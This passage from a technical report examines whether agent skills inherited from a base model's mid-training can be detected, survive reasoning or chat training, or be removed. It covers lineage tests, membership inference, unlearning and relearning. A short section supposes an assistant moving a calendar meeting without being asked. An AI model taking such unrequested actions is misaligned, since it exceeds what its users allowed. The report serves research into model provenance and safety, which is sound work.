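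An outsider could instead compare bases after identical SFT, as Singhal and colleagues did, but would need an otherwise identical base without agent data, because different bases vary too much for other reasons. When Yu and colleagues gave three bases the same 16.8 billion tokens of SFT, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Nemotron 3 Nano, which is about the same size, scored 28.5%. That 33-point gap is larger than any gain from trajectories in NVIDIA's experiments, so agent data probably doesn't explain all of it.

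### Tool use without any fine-tuning

Base models can do better on simpler tests, such as writing a single correct function call. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) mid-trained three small Qwen3 base models on trajectories from an agent using simulated tools. They then tested the models without further tuning on BFCL and two similar benchmarks, ACEBench and API-Bank. Each cell shows the percentage score before and after mid-training.

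| Base | ACEBench | BFCL, non-live | BFCL, live | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 → 39.7 | 29.7 → 33.3 | 9.8 → 20.5 | 59.1 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.7 → 46.6 | 62.8 → 65.5 | 39.3 → 40.9 | 61.1 → 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3 → 65.1 | 69.0 → 70.1 | 43.2 → 53.8 | 76.1 → 81.3 |

Every score improved, so agentic mid-training can give a model a skill that is measurable before any post-training. The experiment had no control trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from extra training or from learning the answer format.

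The table also shows why a score can't reveal where a skill came from. The original 4B base beat the mid-trained 1.7B model on all four tests. Someone who saw only those scores and didn't know the models' sizes would probably guess that the 4B model had the extra agent training.

### Looking for traces of the data

Another approach is to ignore skill and look for signs that a base has seen agent transcripts before. One sign is how likely the base finds them. Yu and colleagues measure this in bits per byte:

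BPB = − (1 / B) · Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the agent's action, and B is the action's length in bytes. A lower value means that the base assigns the action a higher probability. On one set of transcripts, Nemotron 3 Super's base scored 0.100 and Nano's scored 0.149. For a 100-byte action, these scores correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 30,000.

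Mid-training clearly lowers this number. In Singhal and colleagues' long run, it fell from 0.171 to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens and to 0.140 after 500 billion. Detecting the change requires checkpoints from before and after, and even then it could come from the code in the blend as well as from the trajectories. The total drop is smaller than the gap between Nano and Super, although those two figures come from different transcripts.

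The format of a tool call may be better evidence of agent training than its content. Both NVIDIA teams exclude the call's brackets, quotation marks and field names from the score, because Singhal and colleagues found that these otherwise dominate it. That makes sense for measuring skill, but an investigator looking for agent data would be more interested in the excluded part. The investigator could write the same call in the format that the maker's finished models use and in an invented format of similar complexity. If the base model assigns a much higher probability to the maker's format, it was probably trained on that format.

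This comparison should use the first call in a transcript, because a base model can copy the format of earlier calls. Yu and colleagues suspect this copying is why formatting distorted their scores most when the decisive step came early.

Similarly, an investigator could compare the embeddings of a base model's tool-call markers with those of tokens the maker reserved but never used. If the markers were also absent from the training data, the two sets of embeddings should look alike. Qwen3.5-9B-Base is an obvious candidate, since its trained control tokens may include tool-call markers. The comparison has to be made on the base model, because post-training on tool use would train the markers anyway.

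A positive result on either format test shows that the base model's training data included the format, perhaps only in public documentation or a few stray logs, but not that the maker added billions of tokens of trajectories. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because makers use many formats, some without any special markers.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A simple version compares the model M with a reference model R that did not train on the text x:

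s(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_R(x)

A high score means that M assigns the text an unexpectedly high probability, perhaps because M was trained on it. The reference model corrects for texts that any model would predict well.

Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text are hard to apply to agentic mid-training. The investigator needs the text, and most makers have not published their trajectories. Each text also leaves a faint trace, because the model may see it only once or twice. Trajectories from the same harness also share long passages, such as instructions and tool definitions, so a transcript that the model never saw can look like training data.

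Testing many texts together helps detect faint traces. Suppose training on a text raises its score by d standard deviations on average. With n independent texts from the suspected dataset and a known average for unseen texts, the combined signal is about d√n standard errors. If d is 0.05, a single text provides almost no evidence, but 10,000 texts give a signal of 5 standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance.

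The average for unseen texts is hard to estimate because the investigator needs similar trajectories that were definitely not in the training data. If those come from a different teacher model or contain slightly harder tasks, that alone could shift the average by 0.05 standard deviations and produce the same signal. The model's maker could solve this by setting some trajectories aside before training, but an outsider usually can't.

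Membership inference is more promising for public datasets. Even then, it would test only for a particular dataset, so neither a positive nor a negative result would show whether the maker used private trajectories. Public data also complicates skill tests. Qin and colleagues built some of their bug-fixing questions from published trajectories, so a base model trained on those trajectories could answer from memory.

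### Identifying the base under a finished model

A customer may not know which base model a company like Fennel started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find out by comparing weights.

Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small components called hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Unit 1 in one model therefore has no particular relation to unit 1 in a model that started from separate random numbers, whereas a model that descends from another usually keeps its units in the same places.

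The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models, every possible pairing is equally likely. With only 10 units, the chance that all of them fall in the original order is 1 in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between unrelated models. With a threshold of one in a million, it will wrongly link unrelated models one time in a million, whatever their training data. The guarantee assumes that the training method treats all hidden units alike, which standard methods do.

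Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens. That is several times the 100 billion tokens in NVIDIA's full supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary post-training is unlikely to hide a model's base.

A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after training, which defeats the exact test without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that first realigns the units by comparing their activity. It also works when the architectures differ, and it correctly traced layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the larger Llama 3.1-8B. The p-values were close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. For 141 unrelated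 pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when models are unrelated.

But the p-values from this second test are not exact, and 141 pairs are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. This matters if a customer compares a model with many possible bases, because the threshold then has to be much stricter. At a threshold of 0.05, a search through 1,000 unrelated bases would produce about 50 false matches.

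Both tests detect shared weights, not shared data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's output. A base model trained on trajectories from another company's agent would therefore show no link to that agent.

The tests also don't show which stage of the maker's training a base came from. For example, a model built on either the pre-trained or the mid-trained checkpoint of MiniCPM5 would be related to both, so a match wouldn't establish whether the model inherited the mid-training. The customer could check which checkpoint's weights are closer to the model's, but the developer's own training might obscure the difference.

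If Fennel offers its model only through a website, a customer can't compare weights. Black-box lineage tests rely on the model's answers instead, such as its word choice or its mistakes on unusual prompts. These tests have no equivalent of the random starting numbers, so testers have to measure the false-alarm rate on models known to be unrelated. They would need to include models trained on each other's output, which can sound alike without sharing any weights. A model's own account of its origins is poor evidence, because models from other companies sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style enough to hide a real relationship.

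### What a positive or negative result establishes

If "not agent-trained" means that a model lacks agent skills, a positive test result disproves the claim. If Fennel's model can search for flights, recover from an error and update a calendar, it has those skills, wherever they came from. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because performance depends heavily on the prompt and the harness. A fair test would at least give the model worked examples and help with the call format, and try several harnesses.

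On the lineage reading, skill is weak evidence in both directions. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of base models with agent data pass a skill test, as do 50% of equally large ones without it. If a developer starts at even odds, a pass raises the probability of agent data to only about 62%, and a failure lowers it to about 29%. Real base models with and without agent data also overlap in skill, as the APTBench scores of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 show.

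A customer with access to Fennel's weights would do better to identify the base model and then read its maker's report. This would be enough if the base were GLM-5, which Zhipu reports training on agent trajectories. If it were Qwen3, the customer still would not know whether Alibaba had trained it on agent data.

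## Does the skill survive if a developer trains only for reasoning or chat?

Fennel, the invented mathematics company, downloaded a base model trained on agent data and added no agent data of its own. If "agent-trained" refers to skill, whether Fennel can correctly call its model "not agent-trained" depends on how much of the inherited skill remains after its own training. The indirect evidence suggests that much of it does, at least in a form that a little agent training would bring out.

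A direct test would take two base models that differ only in their agentic mid-training, tune both for reasoning or chat, and compare them on agent benchmarks. None of the mid-training studies described so far includes such a test, though other studies may. Most of the researchers, including Singhal and colleagues, gave their models agent training before testing them, while Castellani and colleagues gave theirs no further training. These studies therefore don't show how much agent skill remains after long training on mathematics or conversation.

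### Agent data first, then training without tools

The closest experiment is in *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Moonshot's coding model of the same name. The team mid-trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Base on about 150 billion tokens. The data included about 10 billion tokens of synthetic agent interactions, in which a model searched a repository, opened files and edited them. The team repeated these interactions four times, so they made up over a quarter of the total.

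The next two stages involved no tools. During SFT, the model imitated reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written about which files to change and how. During RL, it received the contents of the relevant files, wrote a fix in a single reply, and earned a reward if the fix passed the tests. This is much like Fennel's training, with bug fixing in place of mathematics.

Yang and colleagues then ran four checkpoints in the SWE-agent harness: the original base, the mid-trained model, the model after reasoning SFT and the model after RL. With no agent fine-tuning, the SFT model did better than the RL model, and both did better than the mid-trained model. The team thinks the RL model may have become too closely tied to the single-reply format.

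So training without tools seems to have made the agent skill easier to use. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that raw bases often fail because they don't follow a harness's format. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to follow a requested format and stop at the end of its turn, and Fennel's assistant would get the same benefit. But Yang and colleagues did not give the same SFT and RL to a base without the mid-training, so practice at fixing bugs could explain the whole improvement.

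The team also measured how much agent training each checkpoint needed, using up to 5,016 trajectories recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original base model needed the whole set, about 403 million tokens, to reach its best score. The model after RL matched that score with 100 trajectories, or 8.4 million tokens, which is 48 times fewer tokens.

That saving comes from the whole recipe, including the SFT and RL. But the mid-trained model matched the later checkpoints once it had 200 trajectories, which implies that mid-training alone gives a saving of very roughly 24-fold.

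It is less clear how much of the saving comes from agent data, because the mid-training mix also contained 70 billion tokens of code changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the saving to abilities that a model can practice without an agent harness, such as locating a bug, editing code and checking its own work. They fine-tuned all four checkpoints on the full set of trajectories and counted how often each agent had a working fix when it first finished editing, over three runs of SWE-bench Verified. The agent built on the original base had 484 working fixes at that point, and the one built on the RL checkpoint had 605. Further testing and revision added 94 for the first agent and 113 for the second, so most of the difference came from the first fix, which the single-reply training had taught.

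### Strong agents from a few dozen examples

If a skill is already in the weights, a few examples may be enough to bring it out. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Zhipu's GLM-4.5 on 78 long trajectories totaling about 3.3 million tokens. Four doctoral students had recorded them while working with GPT-5 on software and research tasks. GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks of the same kind, rose from 45.1 to 73.5, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air's rose from 17.0 to 34.3.

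This experiment can't isolate the effect of mid-training because it started from the finished GLM-4.5, which had also been through Zhipu's post-training, including SFT on tool use. The 78 examples may have built on that training.

GLM-4.5 also gained less outside AgencyBench. Its average on seven other tests of tool use and programming rose from 42.1 to 45.6. The training data may also overlap with the benchmark. One AgencyBench task is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku with replay and a computer opponent, and the sample query that Xiao and colleagues print is almost the same. If that query was one of the 78 used in training, part of the gain came from training on a task very close to one in the test.

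In a result similar to *LIMI*'s, *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that training on 239 trajectories raised the score of GLM-4.6, another finished model, by 47% in relative terms on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. GLM-4.6 had produced the trajectories itself, and the team kept only those that came close to the real code changes. No stronger agent demonstrated the tasks, so the model probably learned to do more reliably what it could already do some of the time. It did get some help from feedback based on the correct changes, which it could use to revise its work.

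A model like Fennel's has had no agent post-training, so it might need more than 78 examples. Kimi-Dev's 100 trajectories are a better guide to how many it would need, though Kimi-Dev had already had a great deal of training on code.

### Rewards that teach nothing

Even a hundred trajectories teach a model something new about agent work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which can't teach a model which answers are right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding the model for matching wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

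Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before RL, it wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Starting every answer with a sentence announcing the use of Python added 15 points, achieving much of the improvement without any training. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

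It is odd that random rewards do anything at all. The RL method in this study, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards for the group. A positive weight makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With random rewards the weights average zero, so the changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace what is left over to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability in relative terms. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Over many updates, this favors whatever the model already tends to write. When the team switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared and scores rose or fell by chance.

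Later work disputes nearly all of this account. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, and argue that a real gain should at least beat what a few examples in the prompt achieve without training. Shao and colleagues' own results give this some support, since even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score considerably. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in training, and finds that only correct rewards give steady gains on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the training activates memorized answers.

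The role of clipping is also in doubt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping doesn't explain the gains, and that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. The effect therefore depends on how well a model suits the task. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

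If contamination were the whole explanation, the study would be about recalled answers and would have little bearing on agents. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide evidence that it isn't. They generated new arithmetic problems and followed OLMo 2 7B through its training:

| Checkpoint | Score before RL | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
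|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | Not given here | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5 | Large | 26.8 |

The last figure depends heavily on the run and the checkpoint. Four of the eight runs produced it, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

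Mao and colleagues also compared two checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Models with the same low score can therefore differ greatly in how much they gain from a little training, so a near-zero score on an agent benchmark does not show that a reasoning model has lost the inherited skill.

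None of these tasks involved agents, so the comparison with tool use is only an analogy. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens and kept the random rewards. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Training seems to bring out an ability only when the prompt cues it. The prompts in Fennel's RL on mathematics include no tools, so this training would probably leave the inherited tool skill mostly unchanged.

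### When fine-tuning makes tool use worse

Fine-tuning can also damage tool use, even when the data comes from agents. Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on three other sets of agent data and compared the results with their own:

| Data added to GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | τ²-Bench, retail | τ²-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 36.8 | 28.0 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 | 34.0 |
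| Coding-agent trajectories from Zhipu | 260 | 29.2 | 39.6 | 38.0 |
| Web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| Code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

After training on web-agent or code-agent data, the model solved fewer than half as many retail tasks as before. If training on a narrow set of agent examples can cause this drop, long training on mathematics might do at least as much harm.

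But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the skill. The same unmodified GLM-4.5 scored 52.6 on the retail tasks when Xiao and colleagues tested it outside their command-line environment, and 36.8 inside it. Fine-tuning could similarly lower a score by making the model favor a format or routine that doesn't suit the test.

In *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, gave Qwen3-8B about 2.4 billion tokens of agent SFT, after which it solved 38.2% of SWE-bench Verified. When they gave the same data to a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, almost all of the DeepSeek version's agent scores fell to about zero.

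The score fell mainly because the model reasoned at such length before each tool call that it hit its 64,000-token limit before it could finish a task. It had just trained on billions of tokens of agent data, so it seems to have had the skill but been unable to use it. A cap on its reasoning might have restored some of the score, but Wang and colleagues didn't try one.

Training for long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Wang and colleagues also list scores for two finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The "thinking" version scored higher than the ordinary one on τ-bench's retail tasks (67.8 to 59.1) but solved fewer SWE-bench Verified problems (10.8% to 17.6%). Alibaba may have trained both versions to use tools, so these scores are weak evidence of how a model with no agent post-training would perform.

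Retraining a model as an agent is the best way to tell whether it has lost the skill or just doesn't express it. If Fennel's training had erased the skill, its model would need about as many trajectories to become a good agent as a model whose base never had agent data. If it needed far fewer, the skill was still there. Kimi-Dev's results suggest that the skill survives, because the model still needed fewer trajectories after both SFT and RL without tools. In Yandex's early comparison, a reasoning-only checkpoint remained a weaker agent than a Qwen model even after agent SFT. This fits with Kimi-Dev's results, since it suggests that reasoning practice alone is a poor substitute for agent practice.

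If a model fails as an agent at release but becomes a good one after an afternoon of fine-tuning on 100 public trajectories, its initial failure gives little protection against anyone who can download its weights. The next section covers the separate problem of removing the skill itself.

### Skill and the tendency to act unprompted

Suppose a customer connects Fennel's assistant to a calendar and asks what time a meeting starts. A model with tool skill can look up the answer. A model with a tendency to act might also move the meeting, without being asked, because it clashes with another one. The safety argument for models without agent training concerns this tendency at least as much as the skill, and a developer could inherit one from the base model without the other.

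The agent benchmarks above measure skill, and none of the studies tests whether mid-training on trajectories makes a model more likely to take unrequested actions.

The nearest evidence is the habit of writing code. Shao and colleagues recorded how often each model wrote Python for a math problem, and how often it was right with and without it:

| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct without code |
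|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The two models that wrote code most frequently did worse when they used it, so a model can have a strong habit of writing code without the skill to use it well. OLMo2-7B, the base of the third model, never wrote code, so the third model's habit came from fine-tuning, which shows that a developer can create a habit by accident as well as inherit one.

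Later training can also weaken a habit. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code at first, then gradually less as it got better at reasoning in words. Fennel's RL would have a similar effect on tool calls only if the model tried to make some during training, since otherwise there would be no tool calls to discourage.

Trajectories could plausibly teach a model a tendency to act. Most of them show an agent that has tools and uses them, so a model could learn to treat the presence of a tool as a reason to call it. K2-Horizon's habit of looking for a folder that didn't exist shows that agent data can pass on behavior that no longer fits the situation. But some developers include examples in which the agent has to ask for missing details before it acts, which might teach restraint. Trajectories could therefore make a model more or less inclined to act,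 and the effect may be small compared with that of a developer's own chat training.

### The two-by-two experiment

Four models would separate the effect of inherited agent data from that of a developer's own:

| | Downstream: reasoning and chat only | Downstream: the same, plus agent data |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream: no agent data** | How far general training goes by itself | What a developer can add later |
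| **Upstream: agent data** | Fennel's case | The usual route to an agent |

The two base models should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same number of tokens, with other text replacing the agent trajectories in one of them. NVIDIA has already built such a pair and tested both models after agent SFT. The remaining step is to train both on reasoning and chat alone, which would take little compute compared with building the pair.

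Each model needs several runs. If scores vary by about one point between identical runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points, so a three-point effect would stand out. The test should also use several harnesses and help the models with the call format. Finally, it should train each model on 100, 200 and 500 agent trajectories, as in *Kimi-Dev*, to see how quickly it learns.

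The comparison between the two models without downstream agent data could come out in four main ways:

| Agent scores after reasoning and chat training | Trajectories needed to become a good agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | About the same for both | The inherited skill is gone |
| Both low | Far fewer with upstream agent data | The skill survives but the model doesn't express it |
| Clearly higher with upstream agent data | Fewer with upstream agent data | The skill survives in usable form |
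| Both high | About the same for both | General training produces the skill, whatever the base |

The first result would support Fennel's claim if the claim is about the skill. Under the second, the claim would be true of the model as sold but misleading about the weights. The third would make the claim false because of what Fennel inherited. The fourth would also make it false, but for a different reason, which choosing a cleaner base wouldn't fix. *Kimi-Dev* suggests that the second and third are the most likely for a coding model. For a mathematics or chat model, the second seems more likely, because nothing in its training resembles agent work.

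Comparing the two models with downstream agent data shows how much inherited agent training matters to a developer who wants to build an agent. If those two performed equally well while Fennel's model stayed ahead of its counterpart, upstream data would matter most to developers who never meant to build one.

Researchers could settle the question about tendency with the same four models. They would give each model tools and requests that either don't need them or permit one action but make another tempting, then count the unrequested tool calls. If Fennel's model made more of these calls than its counterpart without upstream agent data, it would have inherited a tendency to act, even if the two were equally skilled.

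## Can inherited agent training be avoided or removed?

A developer who doesn't want inherited agent training can start from a base model that never had it, or try to remove the skill from one that did. Suitable base models exist, but using one means giving up some reasoning ability, and training one from scratch costs millions of dollars. Removal is much less promising, because current methods can suppress an ability but a little more training usually brings it back.

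### An earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint saved before mid-training should be free of anything the maker added during that stage. One example is Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a model with about 400 billion parameters, saved after 10 trillion training tokens and before Arcee began to lower the learning rate. Arcee states that the checkpoint was not trained on any instruction data. *Trinity-Large-Base* comes from the same run after 17 trillion tokens, with annealing and a long-document stage.

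| Benchmark | What it tests | TrueBase | Full base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| MBPP+ | Short programs | 81.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 81.0 | 83.3 |

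Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that TrueBase was already one of the best-performing bases in the world. TrueBase nearly matches the full base on general knowledge, but it scores 17 points lower on MATH-500, which tests the mathematics that Fennel sells.

Fennel could make up part of the difference by annealing TrueBase on data it chose itself. In a short test for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens, half of them synthetic mathematics, and raised the GSM8K score by 38 points. TrueBase starts from a much higher score, so it would gain less. At the speed of Arcee's run on 2,048 processors, 100 billion tokens would take about five hours, and the missing 7 trillion about two weeks. Fennel would also have to extend the context window, because TrueBase was trained only on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, which is too short for many reasoning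 traces.

Choosing TrueBase over the full base may not help a developer avoid agent data. Arcee doesn't mention agent or tool-use data in its description of either checkpoint. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) describes three phases of pre-training on the same kinds of text, with more mathematics and code in the later phases. It mentions agent trajectories only in SFT, which used coding sessions recorded in a harness called OpenCode. If that account is complete, neither checkpoint was trained on trajectories, and a developer who picks TrueBase to avoid them gives up 17 points on MATH-500 unnecessarily.

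Arcee's labels may also understate the instruction data its base models saw. TrueBase has probably seen some web pages that a model had rewritten as questions and answers, because the data for the run included them. Arcee lists the full base's instruction data as "None", but Sirovatka and colleagues include FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, in the mix for the long-document stage.

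This option also depends on the maker. Zhipu mentions no such checkpoint for GLM-5, and an early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might already contain agent data.

### A base with public data

With Olmo 3, a developer can check the data instead of relying on a description. Its 100 billion tokens of mid-training data break down as follows:

| Type of data | Share |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27% |
| Code | 20% |
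| Synthetic mathematics | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
| Reasoning traces | 8% |
| Instructions | 6% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5% |

None of the 24 sources in this mix is labeled as tool use or function calling. Ettinger and colleagues describe adding function-calling data later, in the SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct.

A few tool calls could still be in the data mix, since several of the reasoning datasets came from other groups. A developer searching for them would have to look for the calls themselves, such as function names followed by arguments, because Ettinger and colleagues removed chat markers from the instruction data. They did so after a trial in which the model kept printing the markers in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0.

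If the search found agent data, the developer could delete it and repeat the later stages from the published pre-trained checkpoint. For the 32-billion-parameter model, mid-training and the long-document stage took about two and a half days on 1,024 processors. Repeating them would cost roughly $120,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Searching the pre-training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens would take more work.

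Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model built on this base, is close to what Fennel wants. Ettinger and colleagues describe its post-training data as covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, with no mention of tools. They compare it with other models of about the same size:

| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) |
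|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | 13.4 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9 | 67.3 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 78.1 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 80.1 |

A mathematics company that chose Olmo over Qwen3 would get a model that does at least as well on AIME but scores about 10 points lower on science. However, all four models are from 2024 and 2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 perform much better.

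### An older base

Model makers had less reason to add agent data in 2024 than in 2026, so an older base is less likely to contain it. The first two rows of the table suggest that such a base can still become a good reasoner. DeepSeek trained a Qwen2.5 base to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, and the distilled model scored 43 points higher on AIME than Alibaba's chat version of the same base. Most of the chat version's weakness therefore came from its post-training. The distilled model was still 22 points behind Olmo 3.1 Think on AIME, but it beat Olmo on science.

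It is harder to estimate how much reasoning ability a developer would lose by using an older base instead of a 2026 one, because published scores mix the effects of the base and the post-training. A fair comparison would apply the same reasoning training to both bases. It seems reasonable to guess that, after good post-training, a 2024 base would score 10 to 20 points lower than a 2025 base on hard reasoning tests. The gap with a 2026 base is probably larger.

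A base model's age is also only indirect evidence of what it was trained on. Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's training data, and base models from that generation can have their own habits. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, wrote Python code without being prompted to.

### Training from scratch on filtered data

A developer that trains its own base model controls everything that goes into it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Arcee AI spent $20 million in total on Trinity Large, including staff, data and three smaller models.

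Filtering the training data adds little to the computing needed for training. In the most detailed test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a technical word list. The strict version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training corpus. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the annealing data and removed only those classified as relevant.

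The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed biology, they did no better than chance when the team scored each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards.

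Filters can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid medical words and phrases from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters but kept the surrounding text. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. In a weaker variant, they left the medical tokens visible but set mₜ to 0 for them, as NVIDIA does with tool replies. A developer could do the same with web pages that contain an agent's log, masking the tool calls and keeping the rest.

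Agent trajectories would need even less filtering, because ordinary text contains so few of them. Most of the money goes on the training itself.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a model that already has it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Normal training changes the parameters θ to lower the loss, and gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on a "forget set" of unwanted text:

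θ ← θ + η ∇L(forget set),

where η is the learning rate. The unwanted text becomes less likely, but so may other text that relies on the same parameters.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's internal activations instead. It minimizes

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

h(x) stands for the activations that a text x produces in one layer, and h₀(x) for those it produced in the original model. The first term pushes the activations for forget-set text, x_f, towards a random direction u, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. The second term keeps the activations for other text, x_r, close to their original values. c sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight of the second term.

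Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested, is similar. It trains small add-on modules so that activations for unwanted text end up at right angles to the original ones.

### How quickly removed abilities return

Unlearning can look complete and still be easy to reverse. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut a 6-billion-parameter model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.2. The retraining text doesn't have to contain what the model forgot. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless public text raised a model's score on hazardous topics from 1.27 to 6.2. When the researchers retrained a model on half of a forgotten text, it produced keywords found only in the other half. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge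 without erasing it.

It is less clear whether unrelated training can accidentally undo unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models they had trained on filtered data still lacked the removed knowledge. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods like RMU, found that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge and irrelevant ones did not. Fennel's training on proofs might therefore not restore a suppressed agent skill, depending on the unlearning method.

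Newer methods have made some progress. *BLADE* (2026) scored best of eight methods in one comparison, but it also did worse after the researchers fine-tuned on the forgotten data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how each training step updates the model, which slowed relearning for every method tested. The best combination produced a model that stayed close to one that had never seen the data, though the relearning attack used only a tenth of the forgotten data.

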